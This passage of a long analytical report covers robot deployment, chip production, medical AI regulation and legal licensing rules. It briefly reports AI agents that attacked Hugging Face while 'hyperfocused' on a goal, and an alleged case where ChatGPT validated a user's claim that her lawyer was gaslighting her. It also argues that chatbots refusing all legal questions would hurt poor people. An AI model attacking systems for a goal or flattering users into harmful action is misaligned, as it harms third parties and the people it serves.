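These results are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Brooks's argument. He cited a colleague's list of household challenges as evidence of what robots couldn't do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of very difficult handling tasks by training its model further, and π0.7 can now make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt inside out. But these robots aren't humanoids, and none of the tasks requires finding something by touch alone.

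### What robots do for money

Robots do less well in commercial work, and companies publish less about it. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes two uses of an earlier model, π0.6. A robot at a laundry business ran without help 92% of the time, and another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. One of the partner companies mentions a "remote intervention team" that takes over when a robot gets stuck.

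Remote help makes imperfect robots useful much sooner. If 1% of the 165 items went wrong and each took a helper two minutes to fix, one person could look after 18 robots. At a failure rate of 10%, the same person could not keep up with two. The laundry robot needed a person 8% of the time, so one helper could serve at most 12 of them. Small gains in reliability can therefore turn a loss into a profit, even if the robots are not fully autonomous.

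In October 2026 Physical Intelligence let other companies train its models on their own data. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader with nobody inside that fills dump trucks on a commercial site in Utah, and a robot that, after four days of work on its model, smooths the edges of parts for its own assembly. It also lists typical failures, such as an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop, and says that some users had trouble with their network connections, but it gives no success rates. Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) reported that later that month the company was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion but had no revenue yet.

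The best-documented job for a humanoid robot was at a BMW factory in South Carolina. International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) reports that Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts there in 1,250 hours over 11 months. That is about 72 parts an hour, a respectable speed for a simple task, but only about 26 hours of work a week, less than one full-time worker. Tesla had only reached early factory tests of its Optimus robot, although it aims to build a million a year.

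Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. Dünya's *İnsansı robotlarda yeni dönem başlıyor! 2027'de fabrikalara toplu giriş yapacaklar* (2026) reports that eight robots from the Shanghai company AgiBot worked around the clock for several days in June on a tablet computer production line. They loaded and moved parts accurately to within a millimetre, and AgiBot claims that they sorted good tablets from faulty ones without error. No one outside the company appears to have checked this claim, and a few days on one line are not enough to show how often the robots break down.

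Shipments of humanoid robots greatly overstate how much work the robots do. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled in 2026, but that most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms. Firm plans for paid work involve far fewer robots. In November, the logistics company GXO agreed to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

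### Where AI research needs hands

Research on AI software requires little physical work, mainly replacing broken parts in data centres, but making chips requires much more. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. AI could automate the first without robots. In the second, AI could design better chips on a computer, but people or robots would have to make and test them, and a wafer of advanced chips often takes three months or more to pass through a factory. The third loop requires building more factories.

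Chip factories already move wafers between steps automatically on overhead rails, but people install, maintain and repair the production equipment. Some of these machines have more than 100,000 parts. Robots that learn from many examples are poorly suited to such repairs, because each fault is rare and a mistake can ruin very expensive equipment. An AI system that can see the machine and tell a technician what to do would probably help sooner than a robot.

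Data centres are an easier place for robots to start. Workers there mount thousands of nearly identical servers and plug in many thousands of cables, so the work has the repetition robots need. Companies can also redesign equipment to suit robots. Brooks describes how warehouses and delivery companies moved towards soft packages that suction cups can grip. Server racks with large handles and simple connectors would be a similar change. Pouring foundations and fitting pipes would stay difficult for longer because every site is different.

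How much physical work limits AI research depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. If it largely can, AI can improve for a long time on existing chips. If it can't, research will grow only as fast as people or robots can build chip factories and data centres. A shortage of robots would keep that growth closer to the speed of ordinary construction but would not stop it, because companies can hire and train more electricians.

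### Automated laboratories

Laboratory science also requires physical work, though it often takes little dexterity. An automated laboratory brings the samples to fixed machines, which measure out liquids or powders in standard containers. This avoids most of the difficulty of handling objects. Software picks the next experiment based on the results of the last, and the laboratory can run all night.

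A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is a well-known example. In 2023 its developers reported that robot arms had mixed, heated and analysed powders for 17 days and made well over half of nearly 60 target compounds. Other chemists disputed whether the compounds were new, and argued that the software had misread some of the X-ray measurements. The robots did the physical work, but the weakness was in judging the results, as in many of the automated AI research projects described earlier.

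Fixed machines can do only the experiments they were built for. Handling an unusual flask or cleaning a blocked tube takes general dexterity, which robots lack. A reaction that takes two days also still takes two days in an automated laboratory, although the laboratory can run a hundred at once. These laboratories matter to AI research mainly as a source of better materials for chips and of results for training scientific models.

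### How fast robot production could grow

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider how physical production would change after AI had automated all thinking. They expect it to accelerate later and more slowly than software. At first, AI would direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make each worker about twice as productive, that better management would triple output, and that the number of manual workers would about double. Together, these gains would increase physical output roughly tenfold within a few years, without better robots.

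The tripling from better management is the most doubtful of these guesses. It would require existing firms to reorganise around AI's advice much faster than they did around electricity, and new firms would have to build or buy factories first.

In the next stage robots would build more robots, along with the factories and mines that supply them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the whole stock could double about once a year with present physical technology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for a fully automated economy from data on American industry. The reasoning is easier to see in a simple formula. Let each dollar of robots and equipment produce *a* dollars of new robots and equipment in a year, and let a share *d* wear out. Then

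doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (a − d).

With invented values of *a* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1, the stock doubles in about one year. If people use two-thirds of the output for things like houses and cars, *a* falls to about 0.27 and the doubling time rises to about four years. So even a fully automated economy grows explosively only if its owners reinvest most of the output.

Current production is tiny by comparison. Manufacturers shipped about 13,300 humanoids in 2025, and the reported quadrupling would bring the 2026 total to around 50,000. The table shows when yearly output, starting from 50,000, would first pass two larger figures. The second is close to the number of motor vehicles the world makes in a year.

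| Yearly growth in output | More than 1 million robots a year | More than 100 million robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2029 | 2032 |
| 2 times | 2031 | 2037 |
| 1.5 times | 2034 | 2045 |

Quadrupling is unlikely to last, because the buyers so far are mostly laboratories, showrooms and companies running trials, and their number is limited. AgiBot, for example, made about 5,000 robots in the first three months of 2026 and only about 5,000 more by June, when its total reached 15,000. It wants to ship 40,000 to 50,000 by the end of the year. Even if that target includes every robot it has ever made, it would have to produce them two and a half times as fast in the second half of the year as in the first.

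Manufacturers could probably expand production of humanoid robots quickly if the robots were worth buying. A humanoid contains far less material than a car, and Unitree already sells one for $13,500. At that price, a robot that replaced even a few hours of paid work a day would soon pay for itself in a rich country. Demand depends mainly on whether the robots can do the work, and the production figures give little information about that.

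### What would show that robots had caught up

In a convincing test, robots would work in places from which their makers had no data. Outsiders would choose the tasks on the day, including some that need touch, such as finding a particular tool in a full bag. Robots that completed 99% of these tasks at close to human speed, without coaching or remote help, would have overcome most of the problems Goldberg and Brooks describe. The air fryer test, with its 5% success rate on a plain instruction, suggests that robots were still far from this in April 2026.

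Customers will provide evidence sooner than any such test. If robots are becoming reliable, one remote helper should be able to look after steadily more of them, and firms should renew their contracts at full price once the trials end. GXO's decision after its trials will be more informative than another rise in shipments. An industrial explosion would also require people to become unnecessary throughout the supply chain. The best measure of that is the hours of human labor needed for each new robot, including the work of miners, machine builders and repair crews, but no robot maker publishes this figure.

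## Medicine: when the technology works but its use is restricted

Some medical software does its narrow task as well as a specialist but gets little use, because regulators, insurers, hospitals and patients all have to accept it. Most robots, by contrast, do little paid work because they are not yet good enough at it. Medicine therefore gives some idea of how long acceptance can take once a technology works. The delay affects AI research only indirectly, because hospitals that don't use AI produce no records of its mistakes. But how soon better models could make people healthier depends largely on it.

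### From a working model to routine care

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for signs of diabetic retinopathy. The disease can cause blindness if untreated. No doctor has to read the photographs, so a family doctor's clinic can test patients who might never visit an eye specialist.

The FDA's permission was the first hurdle. In her 2025 *Works in Progress* article *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa explains that the maker of a program that assists a doctor only has to show the agency that the software matches a product already on sale. The maker of a program that works alone must also show that it will refuse any image it can't judge reliably, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. IDx-DR may test only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease,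 and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if glare or poor focus spoils the pictures.

State law determines who may diagnose, prescribe or sign a report, and FDA approval does not license a program to do any of these. A clinic that uses IDx-DR still needs a licensed professional to treat whatever the program finds.

Liability also limits use. If the program misses the disease, the patient may sue the clinic, the doctor or the maker. Many malpractice insurers now exclude diagnoses that software makes on its own, and one insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". They fear that one faulty program could lead to hundreds of claims at once, rather than the few that a careless doctor causes. The maker of IDx-DR responded by promising to compensate clinics for the program's errors, provided the clinics follow the FDA's conditions exactly.

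Nobody has settled the general question of who should pay when medical AI causes harm. In an October 2026 brief, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, warned that doctors could be blamed for systems they cannot properly check or overrule, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). In November the AMA went further and said that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable for defective products, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants to protect doctors who decline to follow an AI recommendation, which is reasonable when the recommendation is wrong but would also protect a doctor who ignored a correct warning. California has chosen to make hospitals and clinics, along with developers, responsible for AI used in patient care, according to Pitts and Hennessy's *What To Expect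 From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (2026).

Someone also has to pay for the test. In July 2026, Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, proposed a separate payment category for clinical software, with 21 billing codes that include AI eye screening. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) points out that nearly all the cost of software comes before its first use, so paying for each use, as Medicare does for doctors' services, could encourage clinics to run tests that patients don't need.

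Hospitals can still decide not to use an AI program. Its accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on images from a hospital whose data it wasn't trained on. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. A careful hospital therefore repeats the tests on its own patients, and then has to connect the program to its records and train its staff. Patients can also refuse. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* cites polling in which more adults were open to AI in health care if a person made the final check.

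A product with an 80% chance of getting past each of these six hurdles would have only a 26% chance of getting past them all. IDx-DR and its competitors got past them in only a few places. A 2023 study by Kevin Wu and colleagues counted about 15,000 AI tests for diabetic eye disease in American insurance claims. The United States has about 38 million people with diabetes, so even if the study's database missed nine tests in ten, the programs had reached less than 1% of the people who need regular screening.

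### Why demand for radiologists rose

Radiology should be among the easiest parts of medicine to automate, because the images are digital and the tasks are repetitive. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". The FDA has since cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in the field, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

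One reason is that most of these models answer a single question about a single type of image. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the total but cover only a minority of the scans that radiologists read. The models also make mistakes that no radiologist would, such as labelling surgical staples as bleeding.

Reading scans also took only 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. If software did all the reading and nobody had to check it, the same staff could handle about 1.6 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.64). Demand could easily grow that much. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, the wait for an X-ray report roughly halved and doctors ordered more scans, so imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. But many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, so the software would save them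 much more time.

The rules still require a doctor to read nearly every scan, so hospitals could not have replaced many radiologists even if they had wanted to. Rising demand for radiologists therefore does not prove that AI can't replace them. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, claims that AI could already replace "a great deal" of them. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece for the profession, rejects this and argues that patients would bear the risk. Experience so far supports the sceptics. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that the software needs so much checking that it has not yet eased the staff shortage. However, some of that checking is done only because the rules require it.

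An earlier generation of software shows why regulators are cautious. In 1998 the FDA approved programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, after trials in which radiologists did better with them. Medicare began paying $7 extra for each mammogram read with the software, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 43 community clinics found that those using it performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. Medicare kept paying extra until 2018.

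This history supports demanding evidence from ordinary clinics, but it doesn't show that the approval system works, because both the FDA and Medicare accepted the software. Having a doctor read the films didn't prevent the harm either. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the marks found 68%. Many specialists apparently assumed that a film without marks showed no cancer. A rule that a doctor must sign every report may therefore protect patients less than its supporters expect.

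### A large trial in breast screening

Newer software has done much better in MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them look for cancers.

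The final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), concentrates on interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors found before the next screening or within two years. The number of interval cancers is a better test than the number found at screening, because a programme can raise the second number by finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

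| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that screening with AI was no worse than screening without it, and they did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* makes the stronger claim that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. But the rates in the table work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger. Earlier results from the same trial also showed that radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading.

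MASAI supports replacing only one of two radiologists, since a person still read every scan. This would save less of radiologists' time in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The trial took almost five years from the first patient to the final report. Anyone who waits for evidence this good will have to use software that is several years old or assume that the newer version is at least as safe.

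### What governments have allowed

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI make medical decisions. A 2024 law lets it agree not to enforce certain rules against one company for one service while the state collects evidence. Its first such agreement in medicine was with Doctronic, whose AI system began renewing prescriptions around the start of 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the terms. Patients pay $4, answer questions about their health and let the system check their earlier prescriptions. The system then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs, but not injections or drugs for pain management or attention deficit disorder. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system is supposed to work alone.

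Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results for the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72. The first doctor to check agreed with about 66 of these, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with about 70. The system held back the other 28, and the doctors thought it had been too cautious in about nine of those.

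So the doctors thought the system was too strict more often than too lenient. But the sample was small, the doctors worked for Doctronic, and they judged only the information the system had collected, so they could not see a warning sign it had failed to ask about. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, makes this objection in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. Utah has ordered an independent review.

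The state's medical licensing board, which learned of the programme only after it had begun, called for its suspension in April. Utah refused but dropped two drugs from the list. Nolla Health, the company behind a later project, met the board before starting. Since October its app, rather than a doctor, has written prescriptions for acne creams and gels for new patients. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and reviews those for the next 400 afterwards. Later, doctors will check at least 10% a month. To advance, the app must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and identify every patient who should not have the drug. Utah gives these companies no protection from lawsuits.

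Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene. H.R. 238, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorised the system and the state agreed. It had not become law by the time of the Associated Press report, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

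Illinois took the opposite course with therapy. Since August 2025 it has barred companies from offering AI therapy, and it lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork but not for treatment decisions. KFF counts at least five states that restricted AI in mental health care in 2026. Caution makes sense, because there is little long-term evidence about AI therapy and a bad therapist can do serious harm. But a ban also prevents the state from finding out whether AI could help people who can't get a therapist, while Utah's approach at least produces data.

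The FDA is still working out how to judge generative AI, which can answer almost any question and may answer the same one differently each time. Nobody can test every possible input, so in August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on testing such systems somewhat as medical schools test doctors. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the maker would first test the system's knowledge, communication and safety on benchmarks, then confirm its performance with patients or in realistic conditions. The evidence required would depend on how independently the system acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

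The paper is not binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to draft formal guidance on generative AI over the coming year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) gives the industry's view that badly designed rules would delay patients' access to useful tools. A draft Senate bill, the PATIENT AI Act, would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. This would help keep software up to date, since makers must now often seek new approval when they retrain a model.

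The European Union has postponed the part of its AI Act that requires measures such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as sorting emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment, which include many medical devices. Europe's ordinary rules for medical devices still apply, so the delay does not let makers sell untested diagnostic software.

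### Clinical trials

New drugs take longer than software to reach patients, and better AI can shorten only part of the wait. On average, a successful drug takes about eight years from its first test in people to American approval. Trials usually begin with one or two years of safety tests in a few dozen people, followed by two or three years of tests in a few hundred patients and then about three years in hundreds or thousands. The FDA's review usually takes less than a year, so abolishing it would save only a small part of the total.

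Biology accounts for some of the time a clinical trial takes. Suppose 10% of patients with a disease die each year and a new drug cuts that by a quarter. By the usual statistical standards, a trial has to record about 380 deaths to show this reliably. With 2,000 patients, that would take about two years and five months after everyone had joined. With 8,000, it would take about seven months. Enrolling more patients can therefore save time, but only if the drug works quickly.

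The rest is procedure. Each hospital may hold its own ethics review and negotiate its own contract, recruitment is slow, and companies often pause between stages to study the results and raise money. The pandemic showed that people can cut much of this when they want to. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine went from its first trial in people to American authorisation in less than eight months in 2020. The companies overlapped the stages of testing, and infections were so common that results came quickly. In Britain, the RECOVERY trial recruited patients through simple procedures in ordinary hospitals and showed within about 100 days that a cheap steroid reduced deaths from Covid-19.

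Reformers want to make such methods normal by having one ethics review for all the hospitals in a trial, permanent networks that can test several drugs at once, and wider use of early signs that a drug works in place of survival data. The first two carry little risk for patients. The third could save years, but early signs can mislead, so regulators would have to keep checking drugs after approval and withdraw those that failed.

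AI might help more by choosing better drugs than by speeding up trials. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI raised that to one in five, trials using the same hospitals and patients would yield twice as many new treatments, even if each trial took as long as before. If a company instead discovered a thousand times as many promising molecules, it would soon have too few patients to test them all.

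### Errors and delay

People who favour strict rules can point to the failed mammogram software and to programs that lose accuracy in a new hospital. Their best argument is that a bad update can harm patients at every hospital that uses it on the same day. Software can also do well on average while failing a group that is rare in its training data, such as children.

People who want looser rules reply that delay also causes deaths. When a program's mistake kills a patient, the victim can be identified and someone may sue, but nobody counts the patients who would have lived if the program had been available. Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines properly, and that difficulty in getting prescriptions causes about 30% of the problem. That would be about 37,500 deaths a year, but the figures come from a company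 that sells renewals, and they include people who can't afford the drugs and wouldn't be helped by quicker renewals.

The case is stronger where doctors are scarce. If 60 of 100 people with a serious disease can see a doctor, and doctors recognise the disease 95% of the time, they find 57 cases. A less accurate program that recognises it 90% of the time but reaches 90 people finds 81. The case for using the program assumes that patients can get treatment afterwards, and that the program does not send so many healthy people to the clinic that the sick have to wait.

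Even rich places may face this choice. An executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of its current health care providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

Some evidence already comes from clinics with few specialists. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health covered 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians used an AI tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. Patients' reports of their recovery showed no clear difference between the two groups.

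This is better evidence than a benchmark score, because the patients were real and the clinicians were busy. But OpenAI helped to run the study of its own model, and a mistake in the notes does not always harm the patient. The study supports giving AI advisers to clinics that are short of specialists, but it provides little evidence about letting AI treat patients alone, because the clinicians made every decision themselves.

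### What evidence should change the rules

The AMA's October 2026 framework sensibly states that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that authority could then grow or shrink as the evidence changed. This is more flexible than the policy the AMA adopted in June, under which AI should assist doctors and not make decisions on its own, but it raises the harder question of how much evidence is enough.

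Agreement with doctors is a weak test, because doctors disagree with one another and are sometimes wrong. Detecting rare errors also takes far more cases than the Utah projects require. If doctors check 100 prescriptions and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, and after 250 it could be 1.2%. To be confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious error. A few hundred cases may be enough for an acne cream, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but not for heart medicines.

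Regulators also need to know whether having a doctor check the AI's decisions helps patients. Medical Economics (2026) describes an essay arguing that AI alone might soon do better than doctors with AI at tasks such as diagnosis and the management of chronic disease. A trial could settle this for one task by randomly assigning patients to a doctor, a doctor with AI, or AI with a doctor on call. It should run in several hospitals, include patients with unusual conditions, and measure deaths, complications and missed diagnoses. If AI alone did at least as well for every large group of patients, requiring a doctor to sign off on each decision would only add cost and delay, but the requirement should stay if doctors caught serious errors that the AI missed.

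After approval, the makers of a medical AI program should have to report errors and compare each new version with the old one on the same recent cases. A fall in accuracy at one hospital would justify stopping the program there, and a repeated serious error would justify stopping it everywhere. Regulators should also look at how often doctors overrule the program. If doctors almost never do, even on test cases with deliberate mistakes, their checks do not protect patients, and the program needs the stricter tests for autonomous software.

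Regulators should compare a medical program with the care that patients would otherwise get. A program that is slightly worse than a specialist should not be used in a hospital where a specialist is available the same day, but it could save many lives in a district that has none. Regulators could license it only for that district, and withdraw the licence if results there were worse than before.

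## Law: licences, courts and the demand for a human decision

Regulators restrict medical AI mainly because it might harm patients, so good evidence that it is safe should eventually change their minds. In law, such evidence would remove only some of the barriers. Licensing rules limit who may give legal advice, and liability rules determine who pays when the advice is wrong. Many people also want a human to make certain decisions, such as whether to send someone to prison, however well a machine could make them.

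### Who may give legal advice

American states forbid people without a licence to practise law, except when they represent themselves. Anyone may publish general legal information, such as a guide to divorce, but usually only a lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's problem. A chatbot that tells a tenant how to answer an eviction notice seems to do that. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover software, because legislators wrote many of the rules long before software existed.

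Some US states once had looser rules on who could practise law. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes how New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise in 1842, and how Indiana extended it to every voter in 1851. But in 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a document because an unlicensed agent had signed it, reasoning that the licence protected clients from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In 1917, after companies had begun to compete with lawyers for business, Illinois also banned corporations from selling legal services. It is therefore hard to tell how much the rules protect clients and how much they protect lawyers' incomes.

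Licensing rules can block even very simple legal help. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of Upsolve, a charity that trained volunteers to help people answer debt collection lawsuits in New York. The defendant only has to tick boxes on a form, but one box asks about "laches", a defence based on the creditor's delay in suing. A federal judge ruled that the right to free speech protected the volunteers. New York appealed, and a higher court overturned the ruling because the judge had applied the wrong test. A company offering a chatbot that explains such forms has good reason to worry about the same legal risk.

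Most states also restrict who may own a law firm or share its fees. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that this keeps small firms inefficient, because they can't raise outside money to build the central billing and marketing departments that large businesses have. In a 2017 survey, lawyers collected payment for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day. At the average rate of $260 an hour, they earned $52 for each hour worked, before expenses. Hadfield thinks large businesses could serve the same clients for $30 to $50 an hour. AI could reduce the waste without a change in the law, since lawyers are already allowed to use it to send bills and answer enquiries.

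### Places that loosened the rules

Arizona abolished its limits on ownership and fee-sharing, and the number of businesses authorised under the new system grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah let companies apply for exemptions from both the ownership rules and the rules on unauthorised practice. Its regulator received only twenty complaints, but lawyers and business groups asked the state's Supreme Court to limit the scheme. The court made it harder to qualify, and the number of authorised businesses fell from 39 to 11. Curl and colleagues see little evidence of harm to clients in either state. But they point out that clients can rarely tell good legal work from bad, even afterwards, so a lack of complaints is only weak evidence of quality.

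England has authorised law firms that work entirely through AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) approved the first, Garfield.Law, in spring 2025. Garfield guides businesses through the small claims process, up to trial, to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its prices start at £2, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*. The SRA approved a second firm, LawFairy, for immigration work in February 2026. No other country had followed England's approach by April, according to *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026).

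The English firms still depend on people to take responsibility. Scottish Legal News' *England* explains that named solicitors remain accountable for Garfield's work, so a client who gets bad service can complain about a person who could lose their licence.

Some American states have made exceptions for software instead. In the late 1990s a court ruled that a company selling legal forms with instructions had broken Texas law. The legislature then exempted software, provided the seller made clear that it was no substitute for a lawyer. More recently, Colorado's regulator has given low priority to cases against developers of legal tools, according to ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*. The policy will last for an initial three years so that the state can see whether people benefit. Lawyers must supervise the developers, who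 must tell users that they are not lawyers themselves. But Colorado's legislature has also passed a bill to restrict fee-sharing with people who aren't lawyers, according to Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *OARC Update May 2026* (2026).

### Who answers for errors

A client can sue a careless lawyer, and the regulator can take away the lawyer's licence. It is much less clear what happens when a chatbot gives bad advice to someone without a lawyer.

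The best-known American penalty was for false advertising. DoNotPay had sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to check its work. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the final order of January 2025, it had to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also had to stop claiming that its service could replace a professional unless it had evidence, so the order doesn't prevent a company from selling a robot lawyer that works.

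A lawsuit by the insurer Nippon Life against OpenAI raises the harder question of whether a chatbot can break the licensing rules. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she had signed away that right. Nippon alleges that she showed his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and that ChatGPT agreed he was. She dismissed her lawyers and went to court alone. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT helped with at least 44 filings, including one that cited a nonexistent case.

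Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the courts. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It says Nippon should pursue the people who misuse the product (Sawicki, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Misuse Is Users' Responsibility*). It also argues that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot knowingly encourage anyone to break an agreement. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for the tool it trained. Nippon also cites OpenAI's description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The case was still pending in October.

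Even a clear ruling might not settle much. Kalish points out that Nippon relied on Illinois's older law against individuals practising law without a licence and left out the 1917 law against corporations practising law, which seems a better fit. The advice also went to Dela Torre, not to Nippon. If she sued OpenAI for careless advice that cost her money, the court might not have to decide whether a chatbot can intend anything.

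New York Senate Bill S7263 would bar chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that the law reserves for licensed professionals, according to Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026). Anyone harmed could sue the company, even if it had warned users that they were talking to a machine. The bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that a chatbot posing as a doctor or lawyer should face the same standard as a person who does so. Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026) quotes opponents who compare the bill to removing law books from libraries.

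A company with reliable answers would rarely have to pay damages under the bill, because a user would have to show actual harm. But a company can't know in advance which answers will cause harm, and the easiest way to avoid lawsuits would be to refuse all legal questions. That would mainly hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

The bill came close to a Senate vote in March 2026. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went to the Rules Committee in June, and it will lapse at the end of the year unless both houses pass it. Virginia's legislature set aside a similar bill, and one in New Hampshire was still pending in May. Colorado passed a narrower chatbot law, which takes effect in January 2027 according to *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (Fox and Shah, 2026). As drafted, it stops companies from implying that a chatbot's answers are equivalent to a licensed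 professional's. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that New York's governor vetoed even a mild bill requiring AI products to warn users of possible errors, partly because it might have violated free speech.

### What AI does for lawyers

Lawyers may use AI as long as they take responsibility for the result, and there is good evidence that it helps. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent, a commercial tool that looks up legal sources before it answers. In the trial, 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing to a client. They did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, with the combinations chosen at random.

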